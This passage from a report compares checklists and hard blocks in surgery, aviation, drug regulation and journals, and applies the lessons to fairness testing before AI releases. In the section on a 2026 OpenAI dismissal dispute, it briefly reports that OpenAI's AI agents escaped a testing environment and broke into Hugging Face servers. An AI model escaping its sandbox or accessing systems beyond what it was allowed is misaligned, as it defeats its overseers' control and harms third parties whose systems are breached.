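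In 2009 England began a two-year programme, Matching Michigan, to try to repeat the result in more than 200 units. Infections fell by more than 60 per cent, according to Infection Control Today, but the research report, *Matching Michigan*, concludes that the fall was probably part of a wider decline in hospital infections that was happening anyway. For *Explaining Matching Michigan*, Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013) interviewed 98 staff and observed 19 units to find out why the programme had apparently done no better than that trend.

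The English result also weakens the evidence from Michigan. The two falls were about the same size, and in a simple before-and-after comparison the English programme would have seemed responsible for all of its fall. Pronovost and colleagues had no figures from Michigan units outside their project. They argue that nobody saw similar falls in other states at the time, which supports their case but is weaker evidence than a comparison group would provide.

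A randomised trial in Brazil, published in *JAMA* in 2016, tested a broader checklist used on daily rounds, together with goal setting and prompts for doctors to act on the goals. Fifty-nine intensive care units used it and 59 carried on as usual. Staff with the checklist improved some steps of care, such as using gentler ventilator settings. In hospital, 32.9 per cent of patients died with the checklist and 34.8 per cent without it, but the difference disappeared after adjustment. The trial measured deaths from all causes among very ill patients, which are much harder to reduce than one type of infection.

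### Recorded and observed completion

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in 92 per cent of operations in the spring of 2010 and in at least 98 per cent from then on. A coordinator at each hospital, often an operating-room nurse, usually decided whether a checklist counted as complete.

Written records can overstate how fully staff complete a checklist. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (2025) compares video of 45 planned gynaecological operations in one operating room with the patients' electronic records. The team held the sign-in and the time-out every time, and the sign-out in 80 per cent of operations. The records showed 89 per cent of the checklist items as completed, but the video showed only 47 per cent. On average, about a quarter of the people in the room did not stop what they were doing for the checklist.

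This was a single room, but evidence from elsewhere is similar. For *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (2015), Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues sent trained observers to watch 854 operations at ten Colorado hospitals that described the checklist as standard practice. Teams often did not fully comply with it. Most of the staff interviewed for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (2014) described incomplete and inconsistent use. Several said colleagues marked the review as complete when it was not.

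### Explanations for the conflicting results

Many supporters of the checklist blame Ontario's result on staff who reported using it without properly carrying it out. The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape made this argument in an editorial published with the study (The Hospitalist, *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*). Atul Gawande, the senior researcher on the eight-city study, has similarly warned that checklists won't save lives if teams treat them as "just ticking a box" (Medical Xpress, 2017). Urbach and colleagues accept that poor adherence may explain their result. They cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the list in only 39 per cent of operations after it became mandatory. The odds of death there fell by about three-quarters, but only for patients whose list was complete.

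The Dutch figures are weaker evidence than they look. Staff are most likely to skip items when a patient is bleeding badly and everyone is in a hurry, so patients with incomplete lists would die more often even if the list did nothing. Urbach and colleagues make the same point. The eight-city study also makes weak fidelity a less convincing explanation for the Ontario results. After the checklist arrived in those eight cities, staff still missed at least one of the six measured steps for 43 per cent of patients, yet complications fell by more than a third. Weak fidelity remains plausible, but nobody observed enough operations in Ontario to confirm it.

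Some of the large gains may reflect improvements that were already under way. Such trends probably account for much of the fall in infections in England, and they may have contributed to the gains in Michigan and the eight cities. They cannot easily explain the small effect in Ontario, because surgery tends to become safer over time, which would have made the checklist look better than it was. The Norwegian trial and the South Carolina study compared groups with and without the checklist over the same period, and patients with it still did better.

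The Ontario study was large enough to detect a large benefit, but it could have missed a small one. By a rough calculation that treats operations as independent, a study of its size would detect a 14 per cent fall in deaths about four times out of five, and would almost certainly detect the halving seen in the eight cities. Its results are compatible with anything from a 20 per cent reduction in the odds of death to a 3 per cent increase. If the observed fall was real and the checklist caused it, about 64 fewer patients died in three months, which most people would consider well worth a few minutes per operation. The leaders of Canada's checklist campaign objected to the study's methods and conclusions in Longwoods, and worried that its publication would harm patients. The finding that the checklist did not produce a dramatic improvement across Ontario is still hard to dispute.

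Training and local support may explain much of the improvement that people attribute to the checklist. The researchers visited all eight hospitals in the 2009 study. Members of the Norwegian implementation team gave advice in operating rooms and put compliance rates on posters outside. Michigan's programme included coaching, and South Carolina's had twelve steps. Ontario required no team training, although 97 of its 101 hospitals ran some kind of educational programme, which may have ranged from a lecture to months of practice. Early adopters, who were presumably keener, did no better than late ones. But support isn't sufficient, since England and Brazil both provided some without a clear effect on the main outcome.

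People also tend to perform better when they know that someone is studying them. Haynes and colleagues checked for this and found that complications fell whether or not study staff were in the room. But the teams still knew about the project, and Urbach and colleagues suspect that this contributed to the early successes. They add that hospitals with good results are more likely to publish them. With thousands of hospitals adopting the list, some would improve by chance alone. In Ontario, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting it and three had significantly more.

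The studies are consistent with a moderate benefit from the checklist where staff often miss basic steps and someone helps the team use it properly. They give little support to the idea that requiring a compliance figure is enough. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* (2016), a review of 25 studies, found that complications fell significantly in ten of the 20 studies that measured them, and deaths fell significantly in four of 18. All four were in developing countries, where there may be more omissions to catch. The review predates the South Carolina results, which came out in 2017.

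Recent reviews have not settled the matter. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (2024) rates many of the studies as having an unclear or high risk of bias, often because they did not randomise patients or conceal from staff which patients received the intervention. *Safety of surgery* (2024) assessed the quality of meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, and found only three on the WHO checklist that qualified. A new trial with a comparison group that does not use the checklist would now be difficult in countries where the checklist is national policy, such as the United Kingdom.

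### What a software team can borrow

Some items on surgical checklists have close equivalents at a release gate. Before cutting, the surgical team confirms that it has the right patient and that the images on the screen belong to that patient. The recruiting company could similarly confirm that its fairness results belong to the model it is about to publish. That check takes a minute and would catch an easy mistake.

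Discussing checklist items aloud could also help AI teams. An engineer who knows that the model performs badly for older applicants may not interrupt a launch meeting to say so. If the checklist requires that engineer to read out the result for each age group, the manager will hear the figure before approving the release. This is an extrapolation, because the hospital studies never isolated the effect of speaking aloud, and a software team may not have everyone in one room.

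Michigan's supply carts suggest that a company should first spend money on the data its teams need to run a fairness test, and then require the test. Requiring chlorhexidine would have made little sense in hospitals that did not stock it.

Most surgical checklist items take seconds, however, while a fairness test may take weeks and delay a launch. The Norwegian trial found no significant increase in the length of operations. Only two items on the WHO list, the oximeter and the antibiotics, required substantial resources, and all eight hospitals in the 2009 study already had both. The incentives also differ. Surgeons have little to gain from leaving a sponge inside a patient, but a product team can gain a good deal by skipping a test. When a nurse in Michigan stopped a doctor, the unit lost a few minutes, whereas a company may lose a contract if an engineer stops a release. The surgical evidence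 is therefore more useful for understanding steps that people forget than steps they avoid.

Hospitals also learn about their failures sooner than AI companies do. Michigan's units received infection counts every month, but applicants rejected by a model rarely report its mistakes to the company that built it. Without such feedback, the company may have only its completed forms to go by, and would need other ways to find checks that were ticked but not done.

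Timing also matters. A surgical team that discovers at the time-out that nobody gave the antibiotic can give it then. But if the recruiting company discovers on Monday morning that nobody ran a two-week fairness test, it has to postpone the launch or go ahead without the result. The company would need to ask the team about the test at least two weeks earlier and use the final pause to check the answer.

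## Aviation, drug approval and biomedical journals: what a hard block adds

In Ontario, surgeons could operate whether or not anyone had completed the checklist, and machine-learning conferences accepted papers whose authors admitted leaving things out. Aviation and drug regulation have stricter rules, which are supposed to keep an aircraft on the ground or a medicine off the market until a condition is met. Biomedical journals can refuse to publish a paper, but some use that power more than others. None of this section's evidence comes from AI, and it ranges from a single accident investigation to a randomised trial.

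### The crash at Bedford

On the night of 31 May 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV business jet ran off the end of a runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, and caught fire. All seven people on board died. The pilots had tried to take off with the gust lock on. This device clamps the moving parts that steer the aircraft, to protect them from wind while it is parked.

A routine check would have revealed the problem. After starting the engines, the crew should move each control surface as far as it will go in both directions. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recovered data on 176 takeoffs by the same two pilots, including their last. The NTSB's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015) lists two complete checks and 16 partial ones. The pilots skipped the check before the other 158 takeoffs, about 90 per cent of the total.

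The aircraft also had an interlock to stop crews from taking off if they forgot to release the gust lock. With the gust lock on, the interlock was meant to stop the throttle levers at 6 degrees, too little for any significant acceleration. When investigators tested nine other G-IVs, the levers moved three to four times that far. At Bedford, the pilot in command felt the levers stop short and switched on the automatic throttle, which pushed them a little further, and the aircraft kept accelerating. The NTSB concluded that an interlock that held the levers at 6 degrees would most likely have prevented the accident.

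Gulfstream had adapted the interlock from earlier models and changed its geometry. US rules required a gust lock to give the pilot an "unmistakable warning" at the start of takeoff, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepted a review of three engineering drawings as proof that this one did. Nobody tested the mechanism on a G-IV. A company that builds a hard block into its publishing software could make the same mistake. Someone should regularly try to publish a model with no fairness results, with an empty results file and with last year's file, and confirm that the software blocks each attempt.

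Gulfstream told investigators that the design had three protections: the interlock, the crew's check of the controls, and a red gust-lock handle beside the lever for the wing flaps. The interlock failed. The other two protections worked only if the pilots checked the controls or noticed the handle, and red is hard to see in the dark.

Nobody outside the cockpit monitored those habits. Under the operator's manual, pilots had to use checklists and could lose their jobs for wilfully ignoring procedures. But the chief pilot, who was responsible for enforcing these rules, was one of the two men flying. The company had passed safety audits, most recently in 2012, when the auditors relied on annual simulator tests and did not observe a flight. The aircraft's recorder held evidence of the skipped checks, but the company had no programme for analysing the recorder's data.

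A pilot who had flown with the pilot in command several years earlier remembered him doing a complete check every time. The pilot in command may have been more careful with an outsider, or the habit may have lapsed later. The NTSB thinks the crew probably drifted into skipping the check, both because a check that never finds anything comes to seem unnecessary and because the two pilots flew almost exclusively with each other. An AI team whose fairness tests have come back clean for two years could start skipping them in the same way.

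### How often other crews skip the check

The NTSB had no figures on how common this was, so it asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), a trade body, to find out. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) covers 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft between 2013 and 2015. Crews made only a partial flight-control check on 15.62 per cent of flights and no check on 2.03 per cent, a total of more than one flight in six.

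These figures come from recorded movements of the control surfaces, which makes them far better evidence of compliance than a form completed by the pilots. But a "partial" check could mean that the crew forgot the rudder altogether or just failed to push it quite far enough. The true rate of incomplete checks across business aviation may also be higher, because only about 1 per cent of operators monitored their flight data, and those were probably among the more careful.

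The crash made little lasting difference. The share of flights with no check averaged 2.80 per cent before the accident and 1.47 per cent after it, but had risen to 2.03 per cent by the end of 2015. An unusually high 6.29 per cent in January 2013 also makes the initial fall look larger. The overall rate of incomplete or missing checks was 17.66 per cent until the NTSB published its final report and 17.58 per cent in the three months afterwards. Accounts of past failures may help people recognise a danger, as the Volkswagen story seems to have done for some students, but a crash in their own profession that killed seven people did not get crews to complete a routine check.

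### Certification by the manufacturer's own staff

An airliner can't go into service in the United States until the FAA has certified its design. The manufacturer has to show that the design meets the rules, and the FAA has to decide whether it does. In practice, the manufacturer's employees make many of these decisions on the FAA's behalf, which the law allows. Since 2005 the FAA has authorised whole companies to do this work through units of their own staff, who were called authorized representatives during the 737 MAX programme. They know the product better than an outsider would, and delegating routine items to them should leave the FAA's own engineers free to examine new or dangerous ones.

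The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that in 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX (32 per cent) to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before certification, it had delegated 79 of 91 (87 per cent). This was not unusual, as four US manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018.

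Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators found that flight-control software called MCAS contributed to both accidents. It could push the aircraft's nose down, and it relied on a single sensor. Boeing had redesigned MCAS in 2016 to give it more power over the aircraft, and later acknowledged that it had run several tests only on the earlier version.

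In *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Yet the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS, and it did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure adds that in several cases Boeing's authorized representatives did not pass important safety information to the FAA, because no rule required them to. A release gate that requires only a fixed set of documents could likewise miss a problem that an engineer knew about but none of the documents covered.

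Boeing had surveyed more than 520 people in its own certification unit in November 2016, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the committee. Of the authorized representatives who responded, 39 per cent believed they had experienced undue pressure, and four-fifths of those had experienced it more than once. They mentioned heavy workloads, schedules and the confusion of having two roles. Boeing's chief executive at the time pointed out that 97 per cent understood how to report such pressure, which is reasonable to measure but doesn't reduce the pressure itself.

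The survey can't show that anyone approved an unsafe design because of pressure. Also, the committee's Democratic staff wrote its report, and they were severely critical of both Boeing and the FAA. But other evidence supports their findings. In a February 2020 draft survey of the FAA's own staff, 54 per cent of those in aircraft certification said the agency did not delegate appropriately, though by then the crashes had given them reason to be critical. Claims Journal (2020) reports that the FAA sent Boeing two letters of investigation, in June 2019 and March 2020, about possible undue pressure on delegated staff. A document from the Senate Commerce Committee describes an employee who tested General Electric engines for the FAA and was also responsible for preparing those engines to pass.

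### Drug trials before and after sale

Drug approval most clearly shows the difference between a test required before release and one promised for later. Since 1962, US manufacturers have had to show in well-controlled studies that a new drug works before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Companies therefore run large, expensive trials that they might otherwise delay or never start.

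Even when a drug needs FDA approval, the strength of the evidence behind it can vary widely. Downing and colleagues (2014), in *Clinical Trial Evidence Supporting FDA Approval of Novel Therapeutic Agents*, found that the FDA had relied on a single pivotal trial for more than a third of the uses it approved between 2005 and 2012. For nearly half, the pivotal trials measured only a surrogate, such as a laboratory result or the size of a tumour, instead of whether patients lived longer or felt better.

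In 1992, after years of pressure from people with AIDS, the FDA created a faster route called accelerated approval. A company can start selling a drug for a serious disease based on the drug's effect on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The law then requires the company to run a confirmatory trial, but it already has income from sales, which a disappointing trial could end. Patients also have less reason to join a trial and risk being assigned to the comparison group when their doctor can prescribe the drug.

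Beaver and colleagues (2018) reviewed 25 years of accelerated approvals for cancer drugs, covering 93 uses. Companies had confirmed a benefit for 51 of them (55 per cent), after a median of 3.4 years. The FDA or the company had withdrawn five, and 37 (40 per cent) were still unconfirmed. Some of those 37 approvals were recent, so the 40 per cent is not a failure rate. The US health department's inspector general provided a better measure of delay in 2022, reporting that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals had incomplete confirmatory trials and that 35 of those 104 had at least one trial past its original completion date.

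Removing a drug that fails its trial also takes time. The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature births. In 2019 the confirmatory trial found no benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

Since Congress changed the rules in December 2022, the FDA may require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and companies must report on their progress about every six months. The FDA does not have to require an early start, and a trial that has started can still run late. But the requirement makes drug companies work on enrolling patients when they have the most reason to. The recruiting company could borrow the idea for tests that take too long to finish before a launch. It could require the team to have the data, a named tester and a first batch of results before release, instead of accepting a promise to test within 90 days. It could also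 set a date on which the software withdraws the model if the full results have not arrived.

### Two checklists for animal research

The ARRIVE guidelines list what a paper about animal experiments should report, such as how many animals the researchers used and how they assigned them to groups. Many journals endorse the guidelines, but papers often leave items out. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance with the ARRIVE guidelines* (Hair and colleagues, 2019) tested whether requiring authors to complete a checklist would help. The researchers randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts submitted to the journal PLOS ONE to either the checklist or the usual process, and trained assessors later checked the papers against the guidelines.

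The journal accepted 762 of the manuscripts, and none in either group complied fully. That standard is harsh, since a paper fails it by omitting one small detail, but only one of the individual items improved either. The share of papers describing how the animals were housed and kept rose from 52.1 to 74.1 per cent, and authors can supply that information from memory. Authors had to submit the form, but a paper could go forward whether or not its text matched the answers.

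The *Nature* journals had more success. In May 2013 they introduced a checklist for the life sciences, which machine-learning conferences later adapted. In *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research improve reporting?*, the NPQIP Collaborative Group (2019) compared papers from before and after the change with similar papers in other journals. The group looked at four safeguards against bias: random assignment, blinding (keeping the people who assess results from knowing which animals received the treatment), a sample size calculation, and an account of any excluded data. Before the change, none of 203 papers on live animals in the *Nature* journals covered all four where relevant. Afterwards about 16 per cent did, while the figure for other journals stayed below 1 per cent.

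The comparison journals make it unlikely that reporting was just improving everywhere. But the checklist was introduced alongside other changes, including closer attention to statistics and more space for describing methods, so the improvement can't all be attributed to it. The two studies also used different standards, and reporting four safeguards is much easier than reporting everything on the full ARRIVE list. Even so, about 84 per cent of the *Nature* papers still did not report all four safeguards.

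Neither study shows that scientists ran better experiments. The *Nature* checklist called for a statement about randomisation in animal studies even if the researchers had not randomised, so they could comply by reporting that they had not. That disclosure helps readers, but it does not improve the experiment.

### Force, independence and the work itself

| Requirement | Level of force | Who checks | What happened to the work |
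|---|---|---|---|
| Flight-control check | Written procedure | The crew | Incomplete or missing on 17.66% of recorded flights |
| Gust-lock interlock | Hard block, as designed | The mechanism, which the FAA approved from drawings | The block failed and the takeoff went ahead |
| Aircraft certification | Hard block in law | Largely the manufacturer's staff, under the FAA | Boeing completed the process, but the FAA misunderstood a dangerous system |
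| Drug trial before sale | Hard block in law | The FDA | Companies run the trials, with varying quality |
| Confirmatory drug trial | Legal duty after release | The FDA, once sales have begun | Benefit confirmed for 55% of cancer uses by 2017; many trials late |
| ARRIVE checklist | Required written record | Authors complete it | No paper fully compliant; one item improved |
| *Nature* checklist | Required written record, with a stricter editorial policy | Authors, with closer attention from editors | Full reporting of four safeguards rose from 0 to about 16% |

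These levels of force were not assigned at random, and jets and drugs differ in too many ways for the rows to form a single scale. Comparisons within a field are more informative. The two kinds of drug trial involve the same regulator and often the same companies, yet only the tests required before sale reliably get done. Drugs with accelerated approval tend to treat rarer or more serious diseases, which makes trials harder to run, but the regulator's loss of leverage after release probably explains a good part of the difference.

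A hard block seems to be good at ensuring that a test happens, but much less good at ensuring that it is the right test. The FDA can turn down a weak trial because its own reviewers examine the evidence. The FAA had equal power to refuse the 737 MAX, but had delegated much of the examination to employees of Boeing, which needed the certificate. An AI company that blocks releases until a file exists, but lets the launch team decide what goes in it, has the same conflict of interest and no outside regulator that can refuse the release.

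### The case against hard blocks

The strongest objection comes from patients, who can die while a drug that works is held back. In 2001 the FDA gave accelerated approval to imatinib, sold as Gleevec, for a form of leukaemia, because it produced striking improvements in patients' blood. Later trials confirmed that the drug worked extremely well. If the FDA had waited for those trials, some patients would have died before they could get it. Economists have made the same argument about the 1962 law. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated that it more than halved the number of new drugs reaching the market and cost patients more than it saved them. Part of that fall probably had other causes, since fewer new drugs were appearing in Britain too. But the law's critics are right that victims of delay are harder to count than victims of a bad drug.

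How much this matters for AI depends on what people use in the meantime. If the recruiting company blocks its new model for two weeks, its customers will keep using the old one, which might treat older applicants worse. A gate that tests only new models can therefore keep a worse model in use. The company could avoid this by running the same fairness test on both models and releasing the new one if it is clearly better, even if it misses the target.

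People also learn to get around blocks. Some G-IV pilots knew that if they had started the engines with the gust lock on, they could release it without shutting down by briefly cutting the hydraulic pressure with an emergency valve. Gulfstream had not approved this, but it works on a parked aircraft. At Bedford, one of the pilots probably tried it at about 150 knots, when the force of the air on the tail kept it from working. The crew could still have stopped safely for about 11 seconds after first noticing the lock, but they spent part of that time on the workaround. Similarly, an engineer who has often got past the publishing software's check by uploading an old results file is likely to do it again when new results would have mattered.

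Finally, a faulty block can be expensive and slow to fix. In a rule published in the Federal Register (2017), the FAA ordered owners to modify the G-IV's interlock and add a functional test of it to their maintenance. It estimated the cost at $18,345 per aircraft, or about $7.8 million for the 425 registered in the United States. That is modest for a business jet, but owners had 36 months from August 2017 to make the change, so a G-IV could legally fly with the faulty interlock for more than six years after the crash. Software is much quicker to fix. The recruiting company could correct a broken block in a day if someone had tested it and found the fault.

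## What practitioners report about testing and what discourages it

An engineer who uploads an old results file to get past a block has decided that the new test isn't worth running. Researchers have studied such decisions mostly by interviewing people who work on AI products. Interviews can reveal reasons that people wouldn't write on a form, but they can't show how often teams skip a test, or how many more tests they would run if one obstacle were removed. Most of these interviews concern fairness tests or "responsible AI", a broad label for work on fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. Researchers have done few such interviews at frontier developers.

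### From improvised to established fairness tests

The August 2026 review by Deng and colleagues covers 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Most relied on interviews, 28 used surveys, and 26 used workshops, with some studies combining methods. Controlled experiments were very rare, and only three studies used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe people at work. About four-fifths of the studies included participants from the United States, and nine included anyone from Asia.

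In the early studies, many participants had never tested a model for fairness. Those who had tested one usually did so after a public incident or because one colleague cared about the subject, and some discovered a bias by accident. In studies published since 2023, many practitioners describe established procedures for fairness testing. Some fairness specialists have built software pipelines for it, and some developers now test out of habit, especially where their employer supports it.

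This is encouraging, but the later studies mostly interviewed different people from the earlier ones. As companies created specialist jobs in responsible AI, researchers could more easily find participants whose job was to test. These participants would report more testing even if ordinary product teams did no more than before. Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. According to Deng and colleagues, those practitioners saw a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously, but a change in attitude doesn't show that teams tested more.

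Checklists may have contributed to the trend. Early studies found that teams rarely used fairness checklists, but by 2024 some data scientists and product managers were adapting them to their own work. During the same years, however, companies also adopted free software for measuring fairness, hired specialists and wrote internal policies, and the European Union was preparing its AI Act. Nobody compared teams that received a checklist with similar teams that received only the other measures, so the trend can't be credited to checklists alone.

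Practitioners have mixed feelings about checklists. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies. The interviewees did not expect a checklist to correct a problem by itself, but thought it could alert expert reviewers, who would then talk to the team. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people who had taken on responsibility for ethics at large technology companies. Their paper, *Owning Ethics*, warns that a repeatable process such as a checklist may offer only "the illusion of completion".

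The shift is also incomplete. Industry professionals interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) said bias testing was typically informal and started by individuals out of personal interest. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos interviewed 26 practitioners across 23 countries for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), and ten said their organisations had no official documentation of fairness requirements. Deng and colleagues also describe a few studies in finance, healthcare and human resources in which companies formally required fairness testing but rarely provided the support or expertise to do it, and the tests remained largely improvised.

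More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give responsible-AI work a low priority. That figure counts papers, not companies, and many participants do this work for a living and may feel undervalued. Still, the complaint appears in both the earliest and the latest studies, so the move towards established testing has not ended it.

### Deadlines, staffing and promotion

Product teams usually control the schedule, and fairness tests have to fit into it. Participants told Ali and colleagues that company leaders set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations. Hardly anyone opposed ethics work on principle. One former employee of a large company remembered teams as friendly but under pressure "to get this thing out". Teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training the model, when a serious problem would mean rushed fixes or a late launch.

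A short schedule can weaken a test without preventing it. According to Deng and colleagues, practitioners in studies from 2024 and 2025 blamed unreasonable time limits for superficial evaluations of bias, and frontier developers have faced similar complaints about shortened test periods. At the recruiting company, a team given two days instead of two weeks might compare average scores by age without checking who reaches the top fifty, and the form would still show a completed test.

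Teams with enough time to test may still lack the staff to do it. Deng and colleagues find that studies often describe responsible-AI teams as severely understaffed, because managers assign engineers to the core model first. Start-ups have the most trouble. In late 2019, Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people working on responsible AI at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). Fourteen worked alone on their projects, and 11 volunteered time outside their official jobs. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to be released.

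Some product managers may not know that their company has a team that could help with testing. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers they knew personally at large technology companies whether their companies had a team for responsible AI or AI ethics. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team. Six replies are far too few to estimate how common this is, but testing is unlikely to become routine if the people who schedule the work don't know who could do it.

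Pay and promotion add to the pressure. An interviewee told Metcalf and colleagues that companies reward employees for revenue, for "launching things" and for clicks. When staff responsible for ethics met, they nearly always discussed how to get some measure of ethics into annual performance reviews. In the study by Rakova and colleagues, many volunteers also could not work out how to present their testing in their evaluations.

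Prevented harms are harder to count than launches. A doctoral student told Ali and colleagues about an internship at a company whose business depended on keeping users engaged. He had to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restraining it. He never saw evidence that strong, and without it the company's default was to keep pursuing engagement. An engineer who finds the age gap before launch could similarly be asked to show how much money the company would have lost by leaving it in place.

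### Unclear ownership

In a study by Rakova and colleagues, people at one organisation often responded to questions about algorithmic fairness by asking, "Whose job is this?" Participants in a study by Metcalf and colleagues could not easily say whether ethics belonged with lawyers, researchers, product designers, policy staff or the people responsible for safety, or which executive should oversee it. If each department can reasonably assume that another is testing the model, the test can be missed without anyone deciding to skip it.

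Even a company with a fairness team may not have settled who should do this work. Some product teams tried to hand all of it to ethics staff, although only the product team understood the model well enough to do parts of it. A director at a large technology company instead told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed the fairness team. He said that each product team had its own standards and that a small central team could not audit everything. He has a point about scale, but academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

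Frequent reorganisations make ownership harder to maintain. The intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier teams had tried. At the recruiting company, a checklist that names an engineer as the tester could be out of date by the next release. One that names a role would stay accurate longer, provided someone notices when the role is empty.

### Missing demographic data

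A team can't compare results by age or race without data on people's age or race. Rakova and colleagues list missing demographic data among the obstacles that can make an evaluation impossible. Twelve of the 26 practitioners whom Boufaied and colleagues interviewed described problems with data, including unbalanced datasets, too few women or people with darker skin, and restricted access to records held by organisations such as banks. Only one of the 26 mentioned lack of time as a challenge in applying fairness, although participants also reported putting fairness behind deadlines. Deadlines therefore matter, but a later launch date would not produce the missing data.

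American lenders have found a partial solution. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how lenders test for discrimination. Many lenders use a statistical method to estimate borrowers' race from their surnames and where they live. They adopted it partly because a paper from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, indicated that they could. The recruiting company might likewise estimate applicants' ages from their graduation dates. This would misjudge people who went to university late, so the company should first check the estimates against a sample of known ages.

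Some companies deliberately avoid collecting demographic data. Participants in *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020) said it is often easier not to collect it and not to draw attention to possible discrimination, unless a company faces outside pressure or wants a reputation for fairness. A checklist item that accepts "data not available" as an answer would let these companies pass without collecting the data.

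### Fear of a recorded bad result

The results of a fairness test might later be used as evidence in court. A product manager quoted in *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* said that lawyers weighed the benefits of testing for bias against the risk that the results would leak or come out in litigation. The worry was greatest when the company had no clear plan for fixing what it found. If the recruiting company records that its model is right about only 60 per cent of older applicants and releases it anyway, a rejected applicant's lawyer could use the record to show that the company knew about the problem.

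A lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing without a legal mandate could add to a firm's legal risk. Under a mandate, a missing test also becomes evidence against the firm, so requiring tests may overcome this obstacle better than encouraging them. The firm would still have a reason to word the results vaguely or choose a test it expected to pass.

Fear of liability also affects what happens after a test. US law forbids lenders from basing decisions on race, and many lenders take this to mean that the people who build a model should not see borrowers' race. A separate team runs the test, and at some firms the model's builders can't see the results. One engineer said they would be told to change the model without knowing how. Another lender gave its builders an automatic tool for estimating bias but limited how often they could use it, because repeated runs might indirectly reveal demographic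 information. These precautions may have a sound legal purpose, but they slow down repairs. Several people described deep frustration with the separation, and some had left their jobs over it.

### The personal cost of raising concerns

Someone usually has to tell the team that the launch should wait, which can feel risky. A former employee of a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that calling loudly for more restraint was "a risky thing to do" because the process made no provision for it. Another participant left the company where he had started the AI ethics work. He expected to find a serious problem close to a launch and have to blow the whistle without protection. Many participants thought the pressure was worse for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work.

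The difficulty of recruiting participants fits these accounts. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who refused cited confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Four participants refused to be recorded. The people who declined interviews may have had worse experiences than those who agreed, or they may have been content at work and just obeying their contracts.

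A public dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to judge a particular case. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. On 9 October 2026, the company said it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

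Three researchers dismissed by OpenAI accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, an independent non-profit evaluator. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can be monitored, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. The three feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

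OpenAI did not specify what the researchers had mishandled, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right. Both could be partly true, since a company can have good reasons to protect sensitive information and still enforce its rules in a way that makes staff afraid to talk to an evaluator. The known facts also concern an investigation after an incident and work on monitoring, not a skipped test before a release. Even so, colleagues who suspect that the researchers lost their jobs for raising concerns may keep quiet about a bad test result, whether or not they are right.

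Requiring testers to read out the result for each age group would also give them some protection, because a tester who reports a gap is only following the procedure. That protection would disappear if managers punished testers for the results they reported.

### A hypothetical cost comparison

Some hypothetical figures illustrate the disincentives. Suppose the recruiting company's fairness test costs $20,000 and has a 25 per cent chance of finding a problem that would cost $400,000 in delay. The company pays a $500,000 penalty if it skips the test and an authority finds out.

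average cost of testing = $20,000 + (0.25 × $400,000) = $120,000

average cost of skipping = chance of detection × $500,000

If a test costs $120,000 and the penalty for skipping it is $500,000, a company with a 5 per cent chance of being caught faces an average penalty of $25,000 and saves $95,000 by not testing. At 30 per cent, the average penalty is $150,000, and testing is cheaper by $30,000. The two costs are equal at 24 per cent. If the chance of being caught stayed at 5 per cent, the penalty would have to be $2.4 million to make them equal.

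Running the test accounts for only a sixth of the average cost of testing. The rest comes from the possibility that the test finds a problem, so even a free test would cost the company $100,000 on average. Each level of enforcement affects a different part of this calculation.

| Level of force | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Reminder | None of the costs; it helps people who already wanted to test |
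| Required written record | Raises the chance of detection, because someone may later read a blank or false answer; may also make a bad result more costly if it can be used in court |
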